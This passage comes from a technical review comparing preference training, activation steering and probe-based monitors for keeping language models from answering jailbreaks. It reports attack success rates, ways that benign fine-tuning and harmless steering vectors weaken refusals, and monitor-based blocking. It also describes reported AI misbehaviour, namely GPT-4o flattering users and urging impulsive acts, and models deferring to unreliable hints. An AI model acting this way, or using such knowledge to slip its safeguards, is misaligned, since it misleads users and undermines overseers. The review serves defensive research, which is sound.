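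They then fine-tuned the base and DPO models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and repeated the tests. They did not redo DPO, and they applied the old steering to the newly fine-tuned base model. These are the averages over the three models, with over-refusal and MMLU scores from before the later fine-tuning:

| | AIM attack success | AIM attack success after benign fine-tuning | Over-refusal | MMLU |
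|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1% | 73.5% | 20.5% | 65.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 27.7% | 65.3% |
| Contrastive steering | 40.7% | 73.9% | 21.7% | 66.3% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% | 73.5% | 20.3% | 65.7% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 28.1% | 61.6% |

Before the later fine-tuning, DPO prevented almost all successful AIM attacks, flow-based steering prevented about a quarter of them, and the two fixed vectors prevented almost none. Results for refusal suppression attacks were similar, with success rates of 28.8% for the base model, 1.7% for DPO, 19.8% for flow-based steering and about 29% for the two fixed vectors. DPO gave far more protection than flow-based steering with about the same amount of over-refusal.

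Most of the increase in over-refusal and the drop in MMLU scores occurred in the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B. In that model, DPO raised over-refusal from 47.6% to 69.2%. Flow-based steering raised it to 63.2% and cut the MMLU score from 57.6% to 43.2%. In the two larger models, neither method raised over-refusal by more than 4 percentage points or lowered the MMLU score by more than 3.

The failure of contrastive steering is surprising, because similar vectors visibly changed Llama 2's answers in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the vectors were too small. Guan and colleagues scaled them to length one and added them at a strength of 1, while the activations in such models are usually many times longer. They also tried strengths up to 4 at several layers. At best, this lowered attack success in Qwen 1.5B from 60.6% to 51.4%, but at one layer of Llama it raised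 attack success from 38.8% to 61.8%.

So the steering vector's direction may be wrong as well as its strength. A vector built from finished answers captures how safe text differs from unsafe text, and that difference may not be what makes a model refuse. The result is stronger evidence against this particular method than against fixed directions in general. Lu and colleagues' capping, which used a different direction and several layers, gave substantial protection against persona jailbreaks.

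### What benign fine-tuning undid

After benign fine-tuning, AIM attack success increased most for DPO, from 2.7% to 43.6%. But the base model also became much easier to attack, so much of the increase may not be due to fine-tuning undoing DPO's effect. DPO's attack success rate was 38.4 points below the base model's before fine-tuning and 29.9 points below it afterwards, while the gap for flow-based steering grew from 10.3 to 13.3 points.

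Under refusal suppression, the two methods got worse by similar amounts. Attack success rose from 1.7% to 14.9% with DPO and from 19.8% to 35.8% with flow-based steering. The base model's rate rose to 39.4%, so flow-based steering lost more than half of its advantage over the base model, while DPO lost only a tenth. The DPO models were still the safest on average after fine-tuning under both attacks.

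The averages combine very different results. After ordinary fine-tuning, AIM's success rate against the DPO model rose from 0% to 2.9% in Llama, but from 6.7% to 86.9% in Qwen 14B, where the base model reached 96.2%. Testing only one of these models would therefore give a misleading picture of how well DPO survives such fine-tuning.

Flow-based steering was just as unpredictable. In Llama, the AIM jailbreak's success rate fell from 15.3% to 9.9% after fine-tuning. When Guan and colleagues steered at an earlier layer, the jailbreak's success rate was only 7.7% before fine-tuning but 71.2% afterward. The steering setting that looks best when a developer chooses it can therefore fail after the model is updated.

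### Quantity and quality of data

Guan and colleagues also varied the number of training pairs for Qwen 1.5B and tested it with refusal suppression, which succeeded about 35% of the time against the base model. With filtered pairs, each containing one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer, attack success was:

| Filtered pairs | DPO | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
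| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow-based steering did slightly better than DPO with up to 500 pairs and then stopped improving, while DPO kept improving. Contrastive and probe-based steering stayed at about 34% to 35% throughout. Data quality mattered for the two methods that worked, DPO and flow-based steering. DPO only got down to 9.9% with all 63,094 unfiltered pairs, much worse than with the 5,406 filtered ones, and flow-based steering never got below 30% on unfiltered data.

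Steering's advantage when there are few examples fits the pattern in Wehner and colleagues' survey, but part of it may come from the training schedule. With the listed settings, DPO updates this model's weights once per 256 pairs and goes through the data twice, so 100 pairs produce about two updates. Flow-based steering uses small batches and goes through the data ten times, so the same number of pairs produces at least 125. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured fixed training recipes and did not isolate the effect of the amount of data. A developer with only 100 pairs could run DPO for longer, but nobody has reported how that would compare.

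They also trained each method on one kind of harm and tested it on others, with up to 1,500 pairs and three runs per setting. DPO transferred best overall. In Llama, training on physical harm cut attack success on cybercrime requests from 61.2% to 24.9%, while training on cybercrime itself cut it only to 42.3%. The cybercrime set had only 787 pairs, which may explain why training on it helped less, though Zou and colleagues also found that circuit breakers generalised less well from cybercrime than from broader categories.

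Flow-based steering transferred better from general safety data to specific harms than from one specific harm to another. Its results varied more between runs than DPO's, with average standard deviations of 4.5 and 1.8 points respectively. In Qwen 14B, training on cybercrime with either method made the model slightly easier to attack with general harmful requests.

### Blocking answers that a monitor flags

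Developers can change a model's activations to steer it, but they can also read the activations to detect a harmful answer and stop it. Guan and colleagues compared four probes, which read the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with two monitors that read the model's text. Given one harmful and one safe answer, the best text monitor, Qwen3Guard, scored the harmful one higher 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the best probe.

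A different probe, which averages its scores over a moving window of 16 tokens, was the best for catching harmful answers while the model was still writing. It caught 91.3% of them, typically about 14% of the way through, and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe answers. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8%, typically after 3% of the text, but raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe answers. When the probe can use activations that the model has already computed, it needs about 4.5 million operations per exchange, compared with 3.4 trillion for Qwen3Guard, which requires running a second model.

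The researchers then used the moving-window probe to protect the 14B DPO model from jailbreaks after benign fine-tuning. Attacks on this model succeeded 50.0% of the time, averaged over both jailbreaks. Blocking, which replaced each flagged answer with a fixed refusal, cut this to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. For flow-based steering, blocking cut attack success from 63.9% to 5.6%. With blocking in place, the choice of control method made little difference. Asking the model to rewrite flagged answers worked as well as blocking in the 14B DPO model but less consistently in others. Steering more strongly after the probe flagged a problem sometimes increased attack success.

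A monitor can block jailbreaks without reading activations. In a test on a 1.5B DPO model, the probe and Qwen3Guard, a text monitor, both cut the AIM jailbreak's success rate from 18.5% to 2.2%. Against refusal suppression, Qwen3Guard cut the success rate from 9.6% to 1.6%, and the probe cut it to 3.5%. A probe would normally use less compute than a text monitor, but it didn't have that advantage in these tests because the researchers ran every answer through a separate 32B model to get its activations.

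This set-up also leaves open whether a low-compute probe would stay accurate after fine-tuning. The 32B model never changed, so the probe's inputs remained the kind of activations it was trained on. A probe attached directly to the 14B model would have to work despite any changes fine-tuning made to that model's activations.

Another experiment tested whether activations give an earlier warning when a model reasons before it answers. The researchers fed a small reasoning model's written reasoning through the 32B model and tried to predict whether the answer would be harmful. The moving-window probe ranked a harmful case above a safe one 69.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a text monitor given the written reasoning and about 50% for text monitors given only the prompt. When the researchers compared only answers to the same prompt, text monitors given the reasoning did better than the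 probes. Most of the benefit therefore came from having access to the reasoning, whether as text or as activations.

### What the matched test leaves open

The main comparison of jailbreak resistance used one training run per method and model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Neither jailbreak was designed to get past these defences, and an attacker who knew that a model used DPO or a particular probe could search for prompts that defeat it. The success rates are therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how safe any of them would be in use.

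The test also used DPO as a substitute for RLHF, and RLHF with a reward model could produce more protection or more over-optimisation. DPO learned from text and could change the weights, while the three steering methods did neither, so the test does not show which difference made DPO perform better.

### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, help to separate these explanations, although they did not study safety. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to answer ordinary instructions while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is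 0, so a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Alters activations, trained on example text | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Alters weights, trained on example text | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one vector, trained mainly on example text | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds one vector, computed from average activations | 0.239 |
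| Sparse autoencoder | Adds one feature direction | 0.165 |

LoReFT, the highest-scoring trained method, alters activations, so working at run time isn't a handicap in itself. It learns from the same text as LoRA and did better in both models. Directions computed by subtracting average activations were much worse at controlling behaviour, even though Wu and colleagues found that they were among the best detectors of a concept.

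Learning from text isn't enough to control behaviour well either. Wu and colleagues also trained a plain vector to make the example answers likely, and it scored 0.026, the lowest of all. Unlike that vector, ReFT-r1 also learns to detect the concept, and it adjusts the strength of its intervention to how strongly it detects the concept.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly defends sparse autoencoders. It matched features to concepts using tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, instead of labels written by a language model. Steering then came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting, so poor labels had caused part of the original failure. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. But that training on outputs gives prompting a real advantage for anyone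 choosing a method.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) likewise reports that activation steering still struggles to beat prompting, and introduces steering methods that learn to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. These results don't show that prompting is a good defence against jailbreaks, because AxBench doesn't include an adversary. A jailbreak is itself a prompt, written to override the developer's instructions.

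### Two cases where steering keeps up with preference training

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* found that steering with a difference-in-means vector matched or beat two preference-training methods on mathematics and coding across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers computed each vector from 100 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to mathematics or coding questions. They compared steering with DPO and SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model, using each method's best result from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pairs. Steering raised Llama 8B's score on school mathematics problems from 72% to 82%. Making the vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

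The methods that steering was compared with seem to have been weak, however. Steered Mistral 7B scored 53% on mathematics, reportedly 29% higher than preference training, which implies that preference training scored about 41%. Mistral scored 45% with neither method. The same calculation for Llama 3B gives preference training about 62%, no better than the unmodified model. So the experiment mostly shows that steering can help where this preference training didn't. The steering results also use the best strength that the researchers found in a search, and every model's performance had begun to fall by the highest strength they tried.

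Zhang and colleagues trained run-time controllers with a DPO-style loss, which gives a better test of whether weights have to change. In one task, a model had to answer from a supplied passage that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining. Llama 3 8B included the right answer 59.4% of the time at the start, 88.9% after DPO and 82.5% with controllers that acted only on the prompt. When the whole output had to match the answer, the prompt-only controllers scored higher than DPO, at 64.7% against 44.0%. When the controllers acted on every token, the right answer still appeared 81.9% of the time, but the whole output never matched it.

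In a test of summarising online posts, a judge compared summaries from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with summaries written by people. With controllers, the judge preferred the model's summary 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO and 44.4% for the starting model. Adding controllers to the DPO model raised its rate to 68.6%, so the two methods can complement each other. In a test of positive film reviews, the controllers matched DPO's sentiment score while changing the model's word probabilities slightly less.

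Zhang and colleagues used DPO models that others had released, so the controllers and the DPO models differed in training data and computing budget. They tried several controller settings, and the best one differed between tasks. On the passage task with Qwen2 7B, the controllers beat DPO on both measures, but LoReFT and Cao and colleagues' vector beat the controllers. A well-trained run-time change can evidently compete with DPO on some tasks, though none of these tasks involved resisting an attack.

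### Why the results differ

Safety requires a model to treat similar-looking prompts differently, refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one. A fixed vector applies the same push to every prompt. DPO and flow-based steering can both make changes that vary with the input, and flow-based steering was the only steering method that gave much protection in Guan and colleagues' tests. In a mathematics test, every prompt calls for the same kind of improvement, so a fixed vector can help more easily. This would explain why difference in means, which uses a fixed vector, can work for mathematics and fail against jailbreaks, although nobody has tested the explanation by changing only this factor.

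How precisely the developer specifies the behaviour also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested instructions at three levels of detail. Steering matched or beat prompting at the broadest level but fell well behind at the two finer ones. AxBench's concepts are often narrow, so steering is at a disadvantage there. The 2026 study also found that vectors trained on text were consistently stronger than difference-in-means vectors, as Xu and colleagues had.

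The amount of data and the effort put into each method affect every comparison. Steering tends to do better with few examples, while DPO tends to do better with thousands of clean pairs. Tuning one method badly can reverse the ranking, as RAHF's large lead over a weak RLHF baseline showed earlier. The most useful missing experiment would train DPO and an input-dependent controller on the same safety pairs with the same loss, then attack both in the same way. The results would show how much of DPO's advantage comes from changing the weights.

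The comparison may depend on model size. In AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while the score for ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but steering must score higher to beat prompting on a larger model that follows instructions better.

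## What else changes when one behaviour is changed?

In Guan and colleagues' matched test, DPO made the smallest model refuse many more harmless requests, and flow-based steering lowered its MMLU score. Both approaches can also change traits and safeguards that the developer didn't mean to change. A steering vector pushes the model along every difference between the two sets of examples used to build it, while reward-based training strengthens whatever habits were rewarded.

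### What else a steering vector contains

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The developer runs a few hundred requests through the model with and without an instruction to use JSON, then subtracts the average activations without the instruction from those with it to get a vector. Besides the difference in format, one version of each request contains an extra, explicit instruction, and the model is preparing to comply with it. The answer will also probably start with a curly bracket, which refusals rarely do. The vector includes all of these differences because they occur together in every pair.

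Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, use a simple picture to explain why the extra content matters. Suppose later layers measure harmfulness along a direction $\mathbf{w}$, and the model refuses when the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is above zero. Steering changes the score to

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

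If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, and the added vector has length 15 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with $\mathbf{w}$, every score falls by 3. A plainly harmful request's score falls from 5 to 2, and the model still refuses it. But if a jailbreak has already disguised the same request well enough to lower its score to 2, steering lowers it to −1, and the model answers.

A model can ignore a written instruction to use JSON when it should refuse a request, but a fixed vector that steers it towards JSON is applied at the same strength whether or not the request is harmful.

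### Harmless vectors that weakened refusals

Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. To reduce needless refusals, they built the first from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. To get valid JSON more often, they built the second from 400 requests involving JSON. The first vector cut the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of Llama 2's answers in valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

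Both vectors also made all three models less safe on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% without any jailbreak. The benefit would have been very small, because the unsteered Llama 3 refused only 2% of harmless prompts.

That result is not very surprising, since the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is more worrying because it raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5% despite having no obvious connection with safety. When the researchers added an automated jailbreak, the rate was 77% without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

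Steering changed the models' word probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, which usually determine whether a chat model helps or refuses. An answer that starts with a curly bracket, for example, is already past the point where the model would normally write "I'm sorry".

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made nine contrastive vectors for a wider range of traits, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, the vectors usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

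The vectors' names were a poor guide to their effects. For instance, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, was a better guide. Under one jailbreak, this similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. It also predicted over-refusal in the Qwen models, where a vector pointing away from refusal reduced false refusals and one pointing towards it increased them sharply.

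But when Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector, the effect on attack success shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. The overlap therefore helps to identify dangerous vectors, but removing it leaves most of the danger. The researchers suggest that refusal may involve several directions, of which they removed one, or that later layers may recreate the removed component.

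### Reducing the safety cost

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci, in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, proposed searching for the harmful component of the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Their method learns a unit vector $\mathbf{r}$, projects it out of $\mathbf{v}$, and rescales the result to the original length.

The search is for the $\mathbf{r}$ that best restores refusals on harmful prompts, subject to two limits. On prompts about the steered trait, the model's output must stay close to what the original vector produces. On harmless prompts, the model must be no more likely to refuse than it is without steering.

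Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success rates across the three traits and seven conditions, one with no jailbreak and six with different jailbreaks:

| | Qwen 7B, mean | Qwen 7B, worst | Qwen 14B, mean | Qwen 14B, worst | Llama 8B, mean | Llama 8B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
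| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

The new vectors also resisted the three jailbreaks that were not used in the search. On average, they kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. On harmless prompts chosen to sound harmful, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than without steering.

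When the researchers dropped both limits for one vector in Llama, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the model lost the trait the vector was supposed to give it. Anyone looking only at safety scores would have judged this version the best.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety comes from a separable part of the vector. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their method works, because subtracting a component can also add something new to a vector. Suppose $\mathbf{v} = (2, 0)$ and $\mathbf{r}$ points halfway between the two axes. Subtracting the component of $\mathbf{v}$ along $\mathbf{r}$ gives (1, −1), which becomes about (1.4, −1.4) when rescaled to the original length. The new vector has a large component along the second axis, where the original had none. If that component favours refusal, the edit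 adds protection as well as removing harm. This might explain why attack success in both Qwen models fell below the unsteered level. Under either explanation, a developer can search for and find a vector with nearly the same benefit and much less harm to safety.

### Keeping attention and text intact

Steering can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with safety. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace some of this damage to attention. An attention head compares a list of numbers from the current token, called a query, with a key from each earlier token, and gives more weight to the tokens that match best. The researchers studied steering that adds a vector $\mathbf{r}$ to the query at strength $\lambda$. This changes the score of earlier token $j$, which has key $\mathbf{k}_j$, by

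$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. If every score changed by the same amount, the weights would stay the same. But the keys differ, so some tokens gain weight at the expense of others. Suppose one important token has a score of 3 and twenty unimportant ones have a score of 0. The important token gets about 50% of the weight. If steering lowers its score by 1 relative to the others, it gets only 27%.

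Fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the models' attention in passages of about 250 tokens, and steering often drew attention away from those few. Preventing every shift in attention also removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues therefore removed only the parts of the steering vector that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the heads most prone to this shift. This cut the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. The method doesn't apply directly to vectors in the residual stream, which change queries, keys and the feed-forward computation together.

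A simpler remedy is to leave alone any token that doesn't need steering. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared two ways of doing this with ordinary addition. Suppose that honest text averages 3 along the honesty direction, dishonest text averages 1, and the boundary between them is 2. The first method moves any token below 2 to a fixed target, such as 3. The second reflects it across the boundary, so that 0.5 becomes 3.5 but 1.9 becomes only 2.1. Neither changes a token that is already above 2. (Activation capping works on a similar principle, but only moves an activation as far as the floor.)

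Researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B with system prompts that told the models to be deceptive or dismissive. All three methods restored much of the honesty and compassion, and Llama's single answers remained about equally coherent. This is partly because the researchers only considered settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence score.

In conversations of 5 to 10 turns, ordinary addition made the model repeat itself heavily within and across answers, while the selective methods caused much less repetition. Ordinary addition also reduced scores the most on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers. The reflection method preserved these scores best.

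### How a reward error becomes a habit

The side effects of output-based training come mostly from what the reward favours, since there is no vector to carry unwanted content. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the best-known case, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update went out on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

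The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

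Such an error could affect answers on every subject. The ideal RLHF policy adds an answer's advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, to its log-odds. Suppose the reward gives 0.5 extra to any answer that agrees with the user, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training adds 2 to the log-odds of agreeing, which raises a 10% chance of agreeing to 45% and a 50% chance to 88%. Even if the raters only rewarded agreement about essays and business plans, the reward model may have learned that agreement is good in general. In that case, the language model will also agree with users' mistakes about medicine or arithmetic.

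In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this form in real models. They gave Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models MMLU questions with added hints such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount. The effect persisted even when the source was a dog (one small Qwen model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition"), and when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

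Guo and colleagues used synthetic experiments to illustrate how reward-based training with a KL penalty can change answers both with and without hints. Such training may therefore be one source of a model's habit of following hints. Pretraining could be another, because in ordinary text a statement that the answer is B is usually decent evidence for B.

### What preference training costs in ability and safety

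Early RLHF made models worse at some tasks, an effect researchers called the alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that RLHF lowered GPT-3's performance on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining task into the RLHF updates greatly reduced the losses.

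Later studies mostly found milder side effects. DPO barely changed the average MMLU score in Guan and colleagues' test, and only one of the six methods Sinha and colleagues tried on Qwen3-4B did serious damage. Lambert writes that preference training mainly changes a model's style and slightly improves its capability. The choice of method and settings therefore seems to matter more than whether a developer uses preference training.

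RLHF can make a model's confidence less reliable without lowering its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. The original model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time. After RLHF, the average gap between its stated probabilities and its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

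How far training moves a model from its starting point also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers. When models had learned a new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their old abilities. Under both methods, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted the loss. They rewarded correct answers, so the result may not fully apply to training on preferences, but it gives developers another reason to monitor how far training has moved the model.

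Preference training can also weaken refusals by accident. The DPO loss depends on how much more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Xiong and colleagues cite an analysis by Razin and colleagues (2025), who call this likelihood displacement. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a polite refusal 40% of the time, a curt refusal 40% of the time and real help 20% of the time, and is trained to prefer the polite refusal to the curt one. If the three probabilities become 15%, 3% and 82%, the loss has fallen because the polite refusal is now five times as likely as the curt one, but the model also helps with the harmful request about four times as often. Razin and colleagues report that, in bad cases, DPO can make a model less safe even when the developer is training it to refuse.

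Either approach can therefore undermine refusals, even when the developer's goal is harmless or protective. Training has one practical advantage, because a developer can add examples of behaviour to preserve, such as harmless requests that the model should answer. A basic contrastive vector has no equivalent. Li and Kasneci's two limits provide one, but they require a search that involves the model's outputs.

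### Tests that miss the damage

Testing only knowledge would have missed much of the harm that Li, Fastowski and colleagues found. In Qwen 14B, combining the self-awareness vector with a simple jailbreak brought the attack success rate to 80%. At the highest strength, the same vector lowered the MMLU score only from 78.2% to 77.2%, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, stayed at 62.8%.

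Li and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that performance on MMLU and TriviaQA was virtually unchanged across all the models. MMLU scores fell by up to 8.5 points in Llama 7B and rose by up to 12.3 points in Qwen 7B. The rise probably doesn't reflect new knowledge. Without steering, Qwen 7B scored 46.1%, far below the smaller Qwen 3B's 66.6%, so it may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form, and the vector may have changed how often that happened. Gemma scored 22.0% in every condition, which is below the 25% expected from guessing and left little room to fall. Each Qwen model's TriviaQA score was the same to one decimal place in every steered condition. The vectors may have had no effect on that test, but a developer who saw this result should first check that steering was switched on.

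In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. No single steering intervention worked across a whole model family without breaking the model. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to written answers.

Steering is likely to damage long written answers more than multiple-choice answers. A multiple-choice question usually tests one token, and the model only has to rank the right letter above three others. A written answer takes hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. If steering has a 0.5% chance of derailing the text at each token, it will spoil 0.5% of one-letter answers but about 78% of 300-token answers. Also, some software steers only the tokens that the model writes, so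 a benchmark that reads the model's choice directly from the end of the prompt never tests the steered model.

Asking a model about itself can't replace observing its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four models while they filled in questionnaires and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Across nine ways of making the steering vectors, the directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour, so a steered model could describe itself as cautious and still take more risks.

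OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. User approval was an especially weak check because user ratings had helped to train the model.

### What to test before and after

A developer can catch many of these side effects by running the same tests, with the same prompts and the same judge, on the model before and after the change:

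- Harmful requests, both plain and with several kinds of jailbreak, even if the change has nothing to do with safety.
- Harmless requests, including some that sound harmful, to measure over-refusal.
- Knowledge and reasoning, with written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and the calibration of the model's confidence.
- Conversations of ten or more turns, checked for repetition and loss of coherence.
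- Related traits such as sycophancy and honesty, judged by what the model does and not by how it describes itself.
- For steering, all the settings that the developer plans to use, with a random vector as a control.
- For training on outputs, several checkpoints from the run, scored by people or a judge model that had no part in the reward.

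## How long does each kind of fix last?

A fix can pass every test on the day a developer installs it and still fail later. Users may send prompts unlike any the developer tried, or keep a conversation going for dozens of turns. Someone may train the model further. Or the developer may move to a new model, and then has to repeat the training or extract the steering vector again. Researchers have tested these four kinds of durability very unevenly:

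| | Training on outputs | Steering at run time | Representation changes stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Often, with new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm | Often, in the same ways | Often, for circuit breakers and unlearning |
| Long conversations | In simulated chats of up to 15 turns | In chats of up to 10 turns and in replays | Rarely |
| Further training | Often | Rarely, by reusing the old intervention on the updated model | In a few studies, mostly of unlearning |
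| A new model | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

In Guan and colleagues' matched test, DPO carried over to new kinds of harm better than steering did. In long conversations, chat models drift away from their trained persona. Capping can limit this drift, while adding a plain vector at every token makes the text repetitive. These conversation results come from separate experiments, so they don't show which approach lasts longer. There is much more evidence about the effects of further training.

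### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data. In 2024, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that this can unintentionally weaken the model's safety training, even when the data are harmless. In Guan and colleagues' test, such fine-tuning removed some of the protection that DPO had provided.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. They trained most versions with LoRA on only 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

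The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all seven main models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave advice on how to rob a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. Mathematics and medical exam questions did little damage overall, although the mathematics problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Updating all the weights did more harm than LoRA, raising Llama's compliance from 0.7% to between 53.5% and 84.4%. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change compliance by up to 26 points.

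The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in a model's activations or gradients. Fine-tuning on those examples degraded safety.

A model that refuses less might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might distinguish them as well as before and refuse fewer of them. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on each original model and applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation between the probe's scores on harmful and harmless requests,

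$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful} - \text{mean score on harmless}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

and divided it by the separation in the original model. A result of 1 means that the probe works as well as before.

They did this at two positions. At the last token of the request, the result was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, where the model computes its first word, the median was 0.38 in versions with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the rest. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and harmless ones had stayed where they were.

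The natural reading is that the models still encoded the harmfulness of a request, but that this information had less influence on the state from which the answer begins. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and they also found that a probe for the length of a request got worse at the same position, so part of the change is unrelated to harm. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the geometry of the safety loss. Later training seems to have bypassed the refusals, much as DPO left the old mechanism for toxicity in place and bypassed it.

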